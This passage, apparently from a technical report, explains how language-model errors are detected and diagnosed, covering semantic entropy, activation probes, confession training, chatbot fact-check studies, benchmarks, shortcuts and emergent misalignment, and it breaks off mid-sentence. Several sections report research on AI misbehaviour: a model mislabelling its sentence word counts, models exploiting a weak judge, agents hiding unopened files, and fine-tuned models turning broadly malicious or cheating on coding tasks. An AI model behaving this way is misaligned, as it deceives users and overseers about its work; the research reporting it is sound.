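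Suppose that of ten sampled answers, five are March, three are May and two are June. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten answers are different, it is 2.30. If all ten are March, it is −1 × ln 1 = 0, and the check does not flag the answer even if the person was born in August.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models, the largest being LLaMA 2 Chat 70B. The average AUROC was 0.79, compared with about 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for the entropy of the raw wordings. Some of the remaining mistakes came from the grouping. For example, when asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

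Longer texts require much more work, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they cover. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training a small classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations. This takes less compute but is somewhat less accurate, and because the classifier estimates the same quantity, it should miss the same errors.

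Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets answers that are wrong and arbitrary. It does not help when the model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time.

### Reading errors from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build an error probe, a researcher collects answers, labels them right or wrong, and records the activations that the network computed while writing them. The simplest probe then calculates:

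p = σ(w · h + b)

The list h holds the activations at one token, w holds one learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. This training changes only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. The method requires access to the activations, so in practice only a model's developers and users of open models can apply it.

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They asked open models for long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each of these items as supported or not. An item's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in "born in 2002" the error may lie only in the last two digits. On Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trained a small set of extra weights inside the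 network reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a form of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. The probe also takes much less compute than semantic entropy, because it reads activations that the model computes anyway.

The better version found 72% of the unsupported items at a 10% false positive rate, which is too weak for many uses. In another experiment, they stopped the model and replaced its answer with "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. The monitor raised that accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

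These probes look for invented details, so they can miss a false statement that links two real ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". Obama and Chicago appear together in many texts, and a model can use this association to produce either a true statement about where Obama studied or a false one about where he was born.

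To separate such errors from plain guesses, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model predicts the answer. If this changed the prediction more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the name. For Llama 3 8B, probes distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69, and using the answer's probability to detect them worked no better than chance.

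Some of this similarity is built in, because the researchers defined associated errors by their resemblance to correct answers. But they also found it in parts of the network that they had not used in that definition. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors and about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, which users are likely to ask about. The probes seem to detect whether the model is drawing on something it has learned, which is related to whether the answer is true but is not the same thing.

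### Why a detector can fail on new data

A trained detector uses whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training set. If most of the wrong answers there concern obscure people, it may learn to detect obscurity and then fail to flag a popular misconception. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple probe performed worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, so it cannot fail in this way.

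A probe's performance also depends on the format of the text it was trained on. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts. Using a probe on text from a different model usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. A developer may therefore be able to reuse a probe's training data for a new model, but reusing it for a new kind of task is riskier.

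A detector may need a new threshold even if it ranks answers equally well on both datasets. If all scores are slightly higher on the new questions, the old threshold flags too many answers. If errors are rarer there, a larger share of the flags are false alarms.

An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal must label a photograph of a bus as one of the ten. Flagging images whose top probability is low can miss such errors. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a ReLU classifier can assign a probability close to 1 to a single class for inputs far from its training data.

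A common alternative scores a new image by how far its activations are from those of the training images. An engineer runs the training images through the classifier, records the activations in one of the last layers and averages them for each class. The score is the distance from the new image's activations to the nearest average, usually adjusted so that directions in which the training activations vary a lot count for less. The engineer then sets the threshold so that, say, 95% of ordinary images pass.

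This fails if the network places the bus close to the horses, which can happen because it learned only features that tell the ten animals apart. Test results also depend on which images the engineer chooses as unfamiliar, since a detector that rejects every bus may accept an eleventh kind of animal. The method is designed to detect unfamiliar images, not errors, so it accepts an ordinary photograph of a dog that the classifier labels "wolf".

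### Errors that look certain

The hardest errors to detect are those that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. They then tested detectors on these errors and on errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC over four open models and two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia:

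| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for not varying. Its score can fall below 0.5 because right answers vary a little and so look less certain than the errors. The other rows are more informative. Probes keep some of their accuracy but lose more of it on unfamiliar questions.

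Repeated sampling misses a larger share of errors as models get larger and better. On the science questions, errors that vary from sample to sample became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

A model may repeat an error because it has learned something false, but Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can also give wrong answers with high certainty to questions they can answer correctly. They kept only questions that a model got right six times out of six. Then they put a short text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and some answers became wrong. Even when they used the certainty threshold that best separated these wrong answers from right ones, 10% to 40% of the wrong answers were above it.

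Post-training made this worse. In a pretrained Mistral model, about a fifth of these errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while in the post-trained version about a fifth had 0.9 or more. Simhi and colleagues also used a second introductory text, about two students taking a test. For Llama on trivia questions, the sets of high-certainty errors under the two texts overlapped by 27%, against less than 4% for random sets of the same size, so the errors were not random noise. Unlike the child's request, the second text says that most students get at least one question in four wrong, so a wrong answer may partly be a fitting continuation of the story.

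Sampling the same prompt again doesn't expose these errors, but rephrasing the question might, since the model answered correctly without the introductory text. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing as an extension of their method. Rephrasing would not expose a misconception that the model repeats however the question is worded.

Asking a model to check its own answer is unreliable. The same weights produce the answer and the check, and models are biased towards their own replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this bias can raise a model's confidence in a wrong option from near zero to as much as 60%. Moving the answer into the user's message reduces the bias but gives the model no new evidence. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that wrong answers given with unusually high confidence, which it calls "delusions", tend to persist even when the model sees evidence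 against them.

### Checking against something outside the model

An outside check can expose a wrong answer even when the model is certain of it. For example, one line of code can show that "DEEPSEEK" has one D. But a test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try, and a program can run without errors while answering a different question from the one the user asked.

Checking factual claims requires documents. The checker usually splits a text into claims, searches for evidence on each and has a language model compare each claim with the evidence. This is too slow to do while the user waits, because one sentence can contain dozens of claims that each need several searches. Checkers also make mistakes. Obeso and colleagues tested the web-search system that produced their training labels by planting 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The system caught 729 of them (81%) but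 also flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged. In a separate check of 50 items, a person agreed with the system's labels 84% of the time.

A model can answer wrongly even when it has the right document. Sánchez, of the company Toryx, gave six leading models questions about a made-up collection of financial files. Even when the models were given only the files needed for the answer, they were wrong on 11% to 17% of the questions. When irrelevant files were added, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate rose from 15% to 33%. A later audit found that some of the study's conclusions depend on how its automatic grader treated borderline answers, so small differences between the models mean little. Sánchez recommends giving every claim a "receipt", a pointer to the passage that supports it. A reader can then check the claim by reading the passage, without trusting the model's confidence.

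Proof checkers are the strictest outside test. Khaitan and colleagues required a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, for each conjecture that the model settled. A proof that passes is correct for the statement as written in Lean, but that statement may differ from the intended one. Two of the model's answers worked only because the researchers had left conditions out of their wording. In one case, setting a number to zero made an equation trivial. Both answers were correct for the question as written, but they did not count because they did not help with the question that the researchers meant to ask.

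To catch such gaps, the researchers had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the result with the original conjecture. In an early draft, this exposed a missing condition, without which one of the theorem's assumptions would have been empty. Some proofs also assume geometric facts, because Lean's library does not yet cover that part of mathematics. The checker has removed doubt about the reasoning, so people need to read only a much shorter list of statements and assumptions.

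### Using a second model

A developer who has no outside source to check an answer against can compare it with another model's answer. This works well if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do so, using 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choices among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

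Suppose the first model gets 100 questions wrong and the second also gets 50 of these wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 50, comparing their answers misses 30 errors. If they picked their wrong answers at random, it would miss about 17.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so two of the best models are less independent than you might expect from their different names. When Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers, the judges tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

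Adding more models does not necessarily help detect a wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not show which one.

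Tan and colleagues found less overlap between models' errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. This is compatible with the 60%, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and they used multiple-choice questions, which have few possible wrong answers. Tan and colleagues let the models write their answers freely and counted all of Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly.

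They also found that using the second model's activations worked better than comparing the two models' answers. They fed the second model the first model's answer, trained a probe on the resulting activations, and combined this probe with one on the first model. For repeated errors on an unfamiliar question set, this raised the AUROC from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. A larger second model from a different family seemed to help most. The combined detector still found repeated errors less reliably than it found errors that vary.

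### Training a model to report its own faults

A developer can also train the model to report faults in its answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experimental version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized during training for reporting a fault.

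In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences although the counts were wrong, and then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well, so if it misbehaved in half of them, it would have hidden or overlooked about 9% of its violations. OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. As the model learned to exploit the judge, its answers became worse but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to score well on honesty.

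Confessions suit faults that are evident from a record of the model's own work. The coding agents that left files unopened without telling the user had a record of which files they had opened, so they could have reported the omission honestly. A sincere factual error leaves no such record. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not recognised, and a confident error is usually an unrecognised mistake.

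## Turning one bad answer into a measured failure

On 15 September 2026, the chatbot DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as the UK's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. The example comes from TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026), a Turkish news report on a study by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. An engineer can't tell from one such reply whether the model gives this answer every time or once in fifty attempts, or whether the name came from its weights, an old web page or something earlier in the conversation.

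### Reproducing the error

The engineer first saves everything that could have affected the answer. This includes the date, the whole conversation, the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which come before the user's first message), the sampling settings, any documents the chatbot retrieved and the exact model version.

The model's name alone is not enough to establish which model wrote an answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists one system as Claude Fable 5 with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback", so a second model may have written some of the answers. Retrieved documents are also easy to lose, because the same web search may return different pages an hour later.

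The most important sampling setting is usually the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less probable word. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable word. This makes the error easier to study but doesn't show how often users see the error, so the engineer also needs runs at the original temperature.

Each repeat should start in a new chat so that earlier answers can't influence the next one. *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes a test of three chatbots with 100 prompts on contested subjects such as the independence of Kosovo. The team entered every prompt in a new chat for this reason, and used a separate account for each subject area.

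A few right answers don't prove that the user's complaint was mistaken. If an error occurs in 30% of attempts, the chance of not seeing it is about 17% in five attempts (0.7⁵) and about 3% in ten.

### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact's study shows how much can depend on when someone asks. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), fact-checkers and data scientists put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, starting in mid-July. The five chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Some questions were simple, while others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team wrote benchmark answers and assessed the chatbots' replies by hand on five criteria:

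- factuality
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency over time and between wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. In most of the errors, chatbots presented old information as current, gave one UK nation's rules as if they applied in all four, or did not attribute their claims properly. In one case, a model stopped answering coherently.

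One question was when England last won a major football trophy. On some days several chatbots correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on other days they answered 2022. Several also gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the chatbots sounded equally confident whether an answer was right or out of date.

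These changes have at least three possible causes: random sampling of words, different search results, or an update by the provider. An engineer can't tell them apart from daily answers alone, but could ask the football question 20 times in one day, giving the model the same saved documents each time. If the answers still switch between 2022 and 2025, random sampling is enough to explain it. If they switch only when the chatbot runs a new search, the cause is probably the search results. If they agree within each day but change between days, with the documents and settings held fixed, the provider has probably changed something.

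### Finding where the failure starts and stops

Once the error recurs, the engineer changes one thing at a time. For the prime minister question, the engineer might add today's date to the prompt. If the model then answers "Andy Burnham", it had probably assumed an earlier date. The engineer might also ask about other countries that have recently changed leaders. If the model names the old leader there too, the failure is much wider than one fact about the UK.

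The engineer can test the errors about the four nations in a similar way, asking the same question four times and naming England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland each time. If all four answers are right, the model can give the correct rules and fails only when the user doesn't name a nation, so training it on the rules again would not address the problem.

Some failures appear only after several turns of conversation. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini* cites a report by UNESCO and University College London, which found that many models recall facts about climate change well but quickly abandon them when a user objects. The TechRadar writer tried this by making a slightly inaccurate claim, then claiming to be an expert, then citing an invented study. ChatGPT mostly kept to the scientific consensus, although it apologised for being "too defensive". An engineer can use a similar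 series of increasingly forceful objections to measure how much pressure it takes to change a right answer into a wrong one.

### Sorting failures by cause

The model may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but failed to recall it for this question. It may have misread a source or reasoned badly from correct facts. Or it may have guessed when it had enough signs of its own ignorance to abstain.

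The first thing to check is whether the question or the retrieved documents contained the facts that the model needed. If they did, it misread them or reasoned badly. If they didn't, the engineer adds the facts to the prompt and asks again. A right answer now means that the problem was missing knowledge, failed recall or a guess, while another wrong answer suggests faulty reasoning. Further tests separate the causes that remain:

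| Causes to separate | Test | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge or failed recall | Ask in many other ways, without documents | If right answers are well above chance, the model has learned the fact |
| Missing knowledge or a guess | Allow "I don't know" and state a penalty for errors | If the model now declines, it was guessing. If it repeats the error, it had no usable sign that it lacked the fact |
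| Failed recall or a guess | Ask in many other ways, without documents | If some wordings reliably produce the right answer, recall failed. A guess stays wrong or varies at random |
| Misread source or faulty reasoning | Ask which facts the model took from the source | A wrong fact means it misread the source. Right facts with a wrong conclusion mean faulty reasoning |

"Above chance" depends on the form of the question. A model that knows nothing will get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. The categories also overlap, since a model usually guesses because it lacks a fact or can't recall it. Labelling an error a guess is still useful, because the developer could fix it by getting the model to abstain, without teaching it any new facts.

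An error Gemini made on 4 August could have had either of two similar causes. Asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. According to TRT Haber, Full Fact found that Gemini had taken the total of 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August and subtracted the 2,316 who arrived in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. To classify the error, the engineer asks Gemini which dates the total covers. If it answers "up to 1 August", it read the source correctly but failed to subtract that day's arrivals. If it answers "up to 31 July", it misread the source.

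A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also be made up, so the engineer should check the facts in that explanation against the saved documents.

Adding the facts to the prompt can greatly improve a model's answers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged claims with and without summaries of articles by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. The summaries raised the best setup's score from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that the main limitation is access to the right information, not reasoning. That may be too strong, because a summary of a fact check is likely to include its verdict, which a model can copy without reasoning. To diagnose an error, the engineer should therefore supply the facts but leave out the conclusion.

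A chatbot can find good sources and still misread them. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* tested chatbots on the news. Claude had the best average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim. Typical mistakes in answers about finance were a date off by one day and a return since January confused with a return over the past 12 months. A reader is unlikely to notice such an error without opening the source.

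A test can also rule out memory as the source of right answers. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on BBC News reports from the same day. The weights could not contain that day's news, so a chatbot had to find and read a source or guess. In an earlier, related trial, Full Fact asked the same neutral question before and after it published a fact check, and some errors persisted. The saved search results would show whether the chatbot had failed to find the new article or had found it and still answered wrongly.

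### Measuring how often a model guesses

To find out how often a model guesses, evaluators need many questions that it can't answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed for this. Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from reliable sources, and people reviewed them. At launch, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

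The current version is described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version even though they have not changed. It has three main measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, then scales the total to run from −100 to 100. The third measure is:

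hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

Right answers do not appear in this formula. The rate is therefore a share of the questions that the model did *not* answer correctly.

At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If we ignore partly right answers, it gave 68 right answers per 100 questions, 68 − 46 = 22 wrong ones, and abstained on the other 10. Gemini 4 Carbon (High) had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If R is its number of right answers per 100 questions, the number of wrong ones is 0.11 × (100 − R), and the difference between the two is 54. Solving this gives an R of about 59:

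| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% | 7% |

(The counts for Gemini add up to 101 because of rounding.) Claude got about nine more answers right per 100 questions, but gave more than four times as many wrong ones.

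Newer models have since taken the top places for accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on that measure.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Claude's 69% could be reported as "Claude makes up two-thirds of its answers", when about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, makes this kind of mistake. It defines the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, but reports a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. If 88% of its answers had been wrong, the model could have answered at most 12% of the questions correctly. The figures are compatible under the correct definition, which divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not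 get right. Out of every 100 questions, the model did not get 46 right, and 88% of those is about 40 wrong answers.

A large change in the hallucination rate can also reflect a small change in the number of errors. On the first version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave about 1.8 more wrong answers (23.8 instead of 22.0) and 1.8 more right ones, so the net score stayed the same. The rate rose by nine points partly because it is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and there were fewer of those.

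A model can have a low rate and still know little. Artificial Analysis at one point listed a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate on the first version, 1%. The benchmark consists of hard questions, so none of these figures estimates how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use.

### Building the test set before the fix

A general benchmark is too broad to show whether a fix has removed one particular error. For that, the engineer writes a set of questions around the failure before changing anything. For the prime minister error, it could include:

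| Group | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Failing cases | Who is the UK's prime minister? | Andy Burnham |
| Near neighbours | Who was the UK's prime minister in June 2025? | Keir Starmer |
| Cases that must not change | How many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK"? | One |

The failing cases should include every wording and situation that produced the error. Near neighbours are similar questions that have a different right answer or fall just outside the range where the model fails. They expose crude fixes, such as one that makes the model write "Burnham" wherever it would have written "Starmer".

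For the last group, the engineer chooses cases from the system's ordinary work that it now handles correctly. Some should be questions on which it rightly abstains, because without them a fix that makes the model answer everything could pass. If the set contained only failing cases and the grader counted abstaining as a success, a fix that makes the model decline everything could also pass.

Because answers vary, the engineer runs each question many times and records a rate, such as 12 wrong answers in 20 attempts. The engineer also dates each expected answer, since the correct answer to a question about the prime minister, for example, can change overnight. If a language model does the grading, the engineer records its version too. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis upgraded the models that grade its tests, and scores rose slightly because the grading had improved.

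The engineer then sets aside part of each group and does not use it while developing the fix. All rewordings of one question must go into the same part, because if one wording is used for training and another for testing, the model can pass by memorising the answer. How many cases to hold back depends on how rare the failure is.

Artificial Analysis does something similar on a larger scale. It published 600 of the original 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience and kept the rest private. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, the models should do better on those. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there was no sign of such training.

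A held-back set becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between fixes. If an engineer tries ten fixes and keeps the one that scores best on the held-back questions, that score is partly luck, so the engineer needs to test the chosen fix on questions that weren't used to choose it.

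## Tracing an error to training data or rewards

Once the test set is ready, the engineer can look for the error's cause. Some errors, such as made-up birthdays, have no source in the training data. Others are learned because something in the data or the reward made the wrong output more likely, and removing it should keep the error out of the next model. The cause can be hard to find because it may look nothing like the error. For example, a marker at the edge of an X-ray can lead to a wrong diagnosis, and a model can learn a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

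### Shortcuts

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that were very good at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. To find out what such networks learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained some in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. As in the earlier work, the images with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. The 112,120 images without it came from a single US hospital, and the 408 with it came from websites and figures in scientific publications. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the disease. A network that relies on such a difference is using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the developer wanted the network to detect.

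The networks did well on held-back images from the same two collections, but their predictive performance fell by half on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

Shortcuts were only one possible reason for the drop. Large networks may be especially prone to picking up irrelevant detail, so the researchers also trained two simpler models, but these models' performance dropped just as much. The labels might also have meant different things. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive without any visible sign in the lungs, whereas an X-ray printed in a publication probably shows one. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

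To find the shortcuts, the researchers computed saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the network's output. The maps often highlighted the laterality marker, which labels the patient's left or right side and had a different style in each collection. A highlighted region is only a clue, so they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

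Testing on outside data would not have exposed every shortcut. The networks also used the patient's position in the image, which differed between positive and negative cases in the Spanish data too. Shortcuts may therefore account for some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

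### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained on the same data often have different faults, so the data alone doesn't determine which shortcuts a network learns. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Those models may behave very differently on other data, and the usual test doesn't reveal the difference.

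In one experiment they trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then tested all 50 copies on ordinary photographs and on altered versions of them:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
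| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. A larger classifier with far more pretraining data was more accurate, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points on the contrast test.

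Confidence can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. A hospital with the fifth type of camera could not have chosen between the two copies from the usual test results.

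An engineer can therefore retrain the model with several seeds and run the failing cases on each copy, which is simple but expensive. If every copy makes the error, something in the data or the training procedure probably encourages it. If only some copies do, the data doesn't determine whether a model learns the shortcut, and the engineer may be able to prevent the error by adding examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

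### Narrow training with broad effects

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that the source of bad medical answers may lie outside the medical training data, where an engineer would naturally look first. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

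Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this at OpenAI and found that bad advice has the same effect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

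All the sets of wrong answers produced misaligned models. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, a model asked for quick ways to make money suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The sets of correct answers had no such effect, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also easier to miss when someone checks training data by reading samples of it.

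Wang and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but only once 75% of the code answers were. These figures are not safe limits, since other research has changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

Rewards can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers. The grader returned only a score, so the model had no malicious text to imitate, but it still became misaligned in many of the fields. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to write as many kinds of character, including bad ones, and that shifting towards a bad character makes all the wrong answers more probable at once, along with everything else such a character would say.

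The effect also occurs outside OpenAI's models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The effect varies by question, though. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

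All these experiments used deliberately incorrect data, and ordinary training data is rarely so uniformly wrong. The most realistic case in Wang and colleagues' paper is a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It deceived and hallucinated more, but did not become broadly malicious.

### Traits that pass through generated data

In emergent misalignment, an engineer who reads the training data carefully can at least see that the answers are wrong. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the data looks harmless however closely anyone reads it. The experiment has four steps:

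1. A "teacher" model receives the instruction that it loves cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same weights, but not when they started from different ones. Their theoretical explanation is that when the starting weights match, under certain conditions, a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves its weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

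Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect depended heavily on the size of the add-on, called its rank. In one series of tests, an open Qwen model named the wolf in about 9% of its replies at rank 4, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

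The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student fine-tuned under a prompt that called it ChatGPT named the wolf in 97.9% of replies under the same prompt, but in only 13.0% under an empty one. The original model named it in 8.9%. An engineer who tests a model under a system prompt not used in training could therefore miss a trait almost completely.

Two other studies dispute that LoRA is necessary. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which gives the teacher its preference by altering its activations, found that the trait still passed to the student when all the weights were trained. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the same with lists of numbers from ordinary fine-tuned teachers. They also tested whether the two models have to be the same. For each pair, they counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger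 than that of every control student, which had learned from an unbiased teacher:

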